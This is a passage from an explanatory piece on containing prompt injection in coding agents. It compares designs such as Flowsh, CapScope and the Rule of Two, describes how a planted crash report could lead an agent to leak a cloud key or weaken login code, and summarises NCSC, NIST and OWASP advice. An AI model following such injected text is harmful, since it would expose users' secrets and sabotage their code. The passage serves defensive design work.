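| Flowsh | Send private data to an unauthorised site, or change protected files, without approval | The agent needs approval for many web requests once it has read both the report and private code |
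| Rule of Two | Depends on which property the developer removes | The agent loses strangers' reports, private data, or the ability to make changes and contact the outside world |

Stealing the key is easier to prevent than weakening the login code. Fixing the crash doesn't require sending a cloud key anywhere, so a design can forbid that without affecting the repair. But the agent has to edit some of the website's code to fix the crash. Flowsh's test policy let an agent edit the project folder even after the agent had read untrusted text, so the policy would have allowed the edit that weakened the login code. CapScope would block that edit if the login code were outside the predicted files, but not if it were in the same file as the postcode check.

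A false explanation of the crash could also lead the agent to write a bad repair, even if it edits the right part of the code. So whichever design the developer uses, someone still has to review the change before it goes live.

### Official guidance

The UK's NCSC, the US standards institute NIST and OWASP all advise designers to plan for injections that succeed. In an article for the NCSC, David C emphasizes limiting the harm. In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks, NIST suggests assuming that injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted input, and lists using several models with different permissions as one response. OWASP's recommendations include least privilege, separating outside content and requiring human approval for high-risk actions.

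The NCSC's article, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's recommendations all treat the model as a component that can fail, and they rely on limits outside it to contain the damage. None of them is legally binding, although a customer could write any of them into a contract.
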